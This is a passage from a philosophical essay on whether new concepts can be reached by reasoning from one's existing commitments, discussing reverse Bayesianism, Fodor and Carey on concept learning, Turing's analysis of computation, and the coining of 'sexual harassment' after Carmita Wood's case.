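Brauer defends the narrower claim that if you have no mathematical grounds for doubting some axioms, you have none for doubting what they prove, so you can be certain that whatever they prove is true. This requires you to understand a description of the axioms and recognise that it describes something you accept. Turing's trick fails this test because nobody could recognise U without knowing whether Goldbach's conjecture was true. Brauer argues that Tait's finitist fails it too, because a finitist has no acceptable way to describe all of finitist arithmetic. He concedes that Isaacson's view, if correct, refutes the fully general claim.

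Others look for a compromise. *The implicit commitment for arithmetical theories and its semantic core* proposes that everyone who accepts a theory is committed to a small fixed core, including the claim that the theory's axioms are true. This core needn't prove anything new about numbers. Whether a person must also accept reflection principles depends on why they accepted the theory. Horsten (2021) argues in *On Reflection* that reflecting on a theory you accept can give you warranted belief in its consistency without justifying that belief.

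This helps the computation view only if a person's starting points include their reasons for accepting claims as well as the claims themselves. Two people could accept the same axioms for different reasons, and so be committed to adding different ones. The starting points must also be reliable. People who accepted all three of Parfit's claims about population presumably thought them consistent, and they were wrong. Brauer's argument doesn't apply to them because they had grounds for doubt, but nearly everyone who has moral principles has such grounds. Ana can't become certain that her beliefs about promises are consistent by noticing that she accepts them all.

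### A possibility that had not occurred to you

People can also fail to reach a conclusion because a possibility has never crossed their mind. Suppose Ana wonders why her neighbour let her promise him a lift when his car was working. She thinks of three explanations. On Friday night she thinks of a fourth, that he has agreed to lend the car to his sister, and gives it a probability of 20 per cent. Her made-up probabilities change like this:

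| Explanation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| He wanted company | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| He wanted to avoid paying for parking | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| He doesn't trust the car on a long drive | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| He has promised the car to his sister | – | 0.20 |

Ana has followed reverse Bayesianism, a rule that the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013. When a person becomes aware of a new possibility, the old ones should keep the same probabilities relative to each other. Company was twice as likely as parking before, and it still is. The rule doesn't determine how likely the new explanation is, and neither does ordinary updating, since she had no earlier probability to update.

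*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani 2020) gives two counterexamples. In one, you are staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think it is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Bob is a tenant, so you are also 50 per cent confident that a tenant is singing. Then it occurs to you that the flat may have another tenant. If "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" must stay equally probable, you must give zero probability to the other tenant being the singer.

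Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson had already argued that the rule needs an exception, because becoming aware of a new possibility can also be evidence about the old ones. On their account, two old possibilities keep their ratio only if the new one has no bearing on which of the two is true. They would let the landlord and Bob keep their ratio while "a tenant" becomes more likely, so you might end up with 40 per cent for the landlord, 40 for Bob and 20 for the other tenant, which seems reasonable.

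Mahtani's other example has the same structure. Someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you think the tails side always shows a lion. You then realise that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Heads should stay at 50 per cent, and only the lion should lose probability, because learning about a new design is no reason to think that a fair coin favours tails. If heads and the lion kept their ratio, you might instead give heads 40 per cent, the lion 40 and Stonehenge 20, which would make tails 60 per cent likely.

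Steele and Stefánsson meant their rule for cases where a person either adds a possibility or divides an old one, and these cases seem to do both at once. But such cases are common, and the initial probabilities don't determine which ratio to keep. *Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos, 2024) concludes that we need a theory of how a person's set of possibilities changes before we can say how the probabilities should. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) likewise separates the new awareness from any ordinary evidence that comes with it. In 2022, Pettigrew wrote in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* that epistemologists still had no satisfactory account.

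Mahtani thinks you had an attitude to the other tenant all along, which fits the computation view. If you were visiting what looked like communal accommodation for the first time, meeting another tenant wouldn't surprise you much. If Bob and the landlord were old friends whose small flat you knew well, you would be astonished. You hadn't thought about another tenant in either case, so something else about you must explain the difference. In the same way, thinking about Stonehenge brings out what you already believed about coins.

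de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, also argues that standard probability theory can cope, because becoming aware of a possibility means learning to draw a finer distinction. On this account, Ana's sister explanation was inside some larger possibility that she had not yet divided up. That is plausible for sisters and cars. Mahtani, however, sets aside radically new concepts. It is hard to see what attitude Mersenne could have had to the claim that a program will eventually stop, or what disposition of his would reveal it.

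### Every program is already in the language

A defender of logical induction can reply that its language leaves nothing out. The language can describe any computer program, so if a program could tell which cases fall under a concept, the language already contains a description of that concept. The logical inductor will eventually assign a probability to every sentence that uses that description.

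In this sense, though, anyone who knows the alphabet already has every book. There are 2^1,000 strings of 1,000 binary digits. Even if one of them is a program that applies exactly the concept Ana needs, she can't tell from the string that it is worth considering. She has to find it, pay attention to it, and see how it bears on her promise.

Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm does something a little like growing in awareness. Each day it gives a price above zero to only finitely many sentences, and it brings in more sentences as it adds traders. But it adds traders in a fixed order, regardless of what problem anyone is working on.

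The reply also assumes that we know how to match a new word with a program. If "cruel" or "fair" has open texture, several programs may fit people's usage so far. The language contains all of these programs without specifying which one the word means.

### Fodor: you can't learn a concept you don't have

Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher of mind, argued that nobody learns new basic concepts. In *The Language of Thought* (1975) he treats learning a concept as forming and testing hypotheses about what it applies to. Suppose an experimenter shows you cards and calls some of them "flurg". You guess that a card is flurg if it is green, then find a counterexample and settle on "green or square". You have learned what the word "flurg" means, but testing could only tell you that your hypothesis was correct. To form it, you already had to be able to think "green or square".

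The same goes for more powerful ideas. Someone who could think "this is red and that is round" but could not think "all" or "some" could never propose a hypothesis that used them. Fodor concluded that people are born with their basic concepts, or with dispositions that let experience trigger them, and that all other concepts are combinations of these. He later defended this view even for concepts like "carburettor", which many readers took as proof that the argument was flawed.

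If Fodor is right, the computation view can easily answer worries about new concepts, because every concept a person will ever have is either one of their basic concepts or definable from those.

Susan Carey, a developmental psychologist, disagrees. Her main example in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009) is how children learn to count. Infants can keep track of up to three or four separate objects. They can also tell large collections apart if the sizes differ enough, such as eight dots from sixteen, but neither ability lets them think of exactly seven things.

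Many two-year-olds can recite "one, two, three, four, five", but only as a list of sounds. If you ask such a child for one toy, they may give you one, but if you ask for three, they grab a handful. Some months later they can give you two, and some months after that, three. Then, usually between the ages of three and four, they begin to handle the other numbers they can count to. Carey's explanation is that they notice that, for the small numbers they understand, moving to the next word in the list goes with adding one object. They extend this to the whole list, and the memorised words become number concepts. She calls this process bootstrapping.

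Fodor's supporters can ask how the child picked that parallel. To notice that the next word goes with one more object, the child must be able to think "one more". Lance Rips, Jennifer Asmuth and Amber Bloomfield raised a related problem in 2006. A child who has learned the words up to "nine" could equally well conclude that the list then starts again, so that "one" also means ten. The child's evidence fits both systems, just as Kripke's sums fit both plus and quus.

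Carey's account may still be right about what children do, even if it doesn't explain why they prefer the usual numbers. On that account, children get something from outside, because adults teach them the list of number words before they can understand it. Speakers of Pirahã, an Amazonian language without exact number words, can match a row of objects one for one when they can see it, but Michael Frank and colleagues found in 2008 that they are less accurate when they have to remember the number.

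So a perfect copy of a two-year-old wouldn't contain the idea of exactly seven, though it would contain the ability to acquire it from a list of number words. A defender can count that ability among the child's starting points, as Yudkowsky counted Mary's responsiveness to arguments. But then what the child can eventually think depends partly on which words other people happen to teach.

### Turing and the clerk

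Turing's analysis of computation is perhaps the best example of a new concept that people accepted as a correct account of an old one. In the 1920s David Hilbert and his colleagues wanted a mechanical procedure that would determine whether any statement of first-order logic was valid. A mathematician could show that such a procedure existed by producing one, but showing that none existed required saying what counted as a mechanical procedure.

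Turing did this in 1936 by thinking about a clerk calculating with a pencil on squared paper. The clerk can use only finitely many symbols, because with infinitely many, some would be too alike to tell apart. They can take in only a few squares at a glance and be in only finitely many relevant states of mind. Turing broke the work into simple steps, each of which changes at most one symbol, moves the clerk's attention a short distance, and perhaps changes their state of mind. A table can list what to do for each combination of symbol and state, and a machine can follow the table. Turing then proved that no such machine solves Hilbert's problem.

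Mathematicians could have defined Turing's machines before he did. A table of instructions is a finite string of symbols, and Gödel's methods from 1931 were enough to define in arithmetic what a machine does. In the same year as Turing, Emil Post independently described nearly the same device, and Alonzo Church published a definition that looked quite different. Turing proved that his definition picked out the same functions as Church's.

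Nobody could have derived the claim that Turing's machines can carry out every mechanical procedure, because it equates a mathematical definition with what people had meant by following a method without ingenuity. Turing wrote that any argument for the match was bound to appeal to intuition. Later logicians, including Robin Gandy, thought he had come close to a proof. The conclusion does follow if we accept his assumptions about how a human clerk calculates as axioms, but we still have to judge whether they are true of mechanical procedures in general.

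Gödel's case comes close to testing whether earlier mathematicians would have endorsed the definition on reflection. He had an informal idea of a mechanical procedure and was unconvinced when Church proposed a definition to him in about 1934, but Turing's analysis persuaded him. This fits the computation view well, because Gödel could reject one proposal and accept another before he had a definition of his own, just as the boy in the *Meno* could recognise a wrong answer before he knew the right one.

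Still, Gödel's agreement doesn't prove that there was only one correct way to make the old idea precise. Turing's definition counts a procedure as mechanical even if it takes more steps than there are atoms in the universe. Someone in 1900 might reasonably have said that a method nobody could finish isn't a method. Mathematicians chose to ignore limits of time and paper, which gave them a simple, general definition. They might have accepted a narrower one if they had been interested in different problems.

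### A name for what happened to Carmita Wood

Carmita Wood worked at Cornell University for eight years. A professor there repeatedly touched her, and once kissed her in a lift against her will. She developed pains from the stress, asked for a transfer but didn't get one, and left. When she applied for unemployment benefit, the official asked why she had resigned. She couldn't find a way to describe what had happened and said her reasons were personal, and her claim failed.

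In 1975 Wood asked a group of women at Cornell for help, and they found that they all had similar stories. They planned a public meeting and needed a word for the posters. They considered "sexual intimidation" and "sexual coercion", but wanted something that covered both subtle and blatant behaviour, and settled on "sexual harassment". Miranda Fricker discusses the case in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), drawing on a memoir by Susan Brownmiller. Fricker argues that Wood suffered from a gap in people's shared ideas, and that the gap existed partly because women had had too little influence on those ideas.

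In one sense the concept could already be defined, since "persistent, unwanted sexual attention at work" uses only words that English speakers knew in 1970. But nobody had much reason to pick out that combination of words, because most people classed the behaviour as something else, such as flirting, bad manners or a private quarrel. Rebecca Mason has argued that people in Wood's position may have understood their own experience quite well, even though the wider public had no shared way to talk about it.

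Some of the new verdicts could be derived from existing beliefs. Most people already thought it wrong to threaten someone's livelihood to get something from them, so it followed that a supervisor mustn't demand sex in return for a job. It is less clear whether the other verdicts could be derived this way. The new concept put remarks, touching and threats into one category, and whether this behaviour was sex discrimination was disputed. In 1975 a federal judge in Arizona dismissed a Civil Rights Act case brought by two women who had resigned because of a supervisor's advances, describing the man's conduct as a personal proclivity. The lawyer Catharine MacKinnon argued in 1979 that such behaviour was a form of sex discrimination, and in 1986 the Supreme Court unanimously held that a hostile working environment of this kind could violate the Act's ban on it.

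A defender of the computation view could say that the ban always had this consequence and the judge failed to work it out. That may be right, but it requires a view about what counts as treating someone differently because of their sex. The judge could have accepted the ban without accepting that view, and there was no agreed procedure for showing him his mistake, unlike in Mersenne's case.

Whether earlier reasoners would have endorsed the concept depends on the reasoner. Wood did endorse it, since it described something she had been unable to explain. The judge might have changed his mind after listening to enough women, or he might have kept seeing each case as a private matter. The women also learned facts from each other, above all that the same thing had happened to all of them. An idealized Wood who thought alone for a thousand years would have lacked this evidence, so her original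 doubt was partly empirical. With only her own experience to consider, she might never have seen it as an example of something more general.

### Dividing up the subject

These cases lend some support to Ruthenis's rival view that philosophers mainly look for new conceptual schemes. A good scheme, which he calls an ontology, is a small set of concepts that lets people describe a whole subject briefly and predict it fairly accurately. Chemists, for example, use the concepts of atoms, molecules and reactions. They gave up phlogiston, a substance that burning things were supposed to release, because it had to have positive weight in some experiments and negative weight in others. Using an established scheme may be difficult, but Ruthenis doesn't count that as philosophical reasoning.

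He gives a tentative mathematical test for a good concept. Once you know how the concept applies, the details that it summarises should tell you little more about each other. Here is a made-up example. Suppose that half of all workplaces have a manager who harasses women. Each woman there has a 40 per cent chance of resigning within a year, independently of the others, and at other workplaces the chance is 10 per cent. If you pick a workplace without knowing which kind it is, the chance that a given woman resigns is 25 per cent. The chance that two given women both resign is:

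0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.085

If one woman has resigned, the chance that the other does too is 0.085 / 0.25, or 34 per cent. A clerk who writes "personal reasons" on every form will find that resignations come in clusters but won't be able to explain why. The concept explains the clusters, because once you know which kind of workplace it is, one woman's resignation tells you nothing more about the other's.

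On this view, the search for concepts is still a computation, but it uses examples from the world as well as the person's commitments. Ruthenis also draws on a hypothesis by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth that any efficient reasoner would arrive at roughly the same concepts, whatever its goals. If so, an AI might find the concepts people need without copying anyone's values. The history of computability supports the hypothesis a little, since Church, Post and Turing reached equivalent definitions by different routes. But the hypothesis fits badly with Ruthenis's suggestion that such discoveries often depend on a few particular people.

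The test helps less with the moral side of Wood's case. A clerk could use the new category to predict resignations perfectly and still see nothing wrong with the managers. Ruthenis also considers it an open question how people decide which examples to group before they look for a concept. The women at Cornell had to make this decision when they treated a remark in one office and an assault in another as cases of the same thing.
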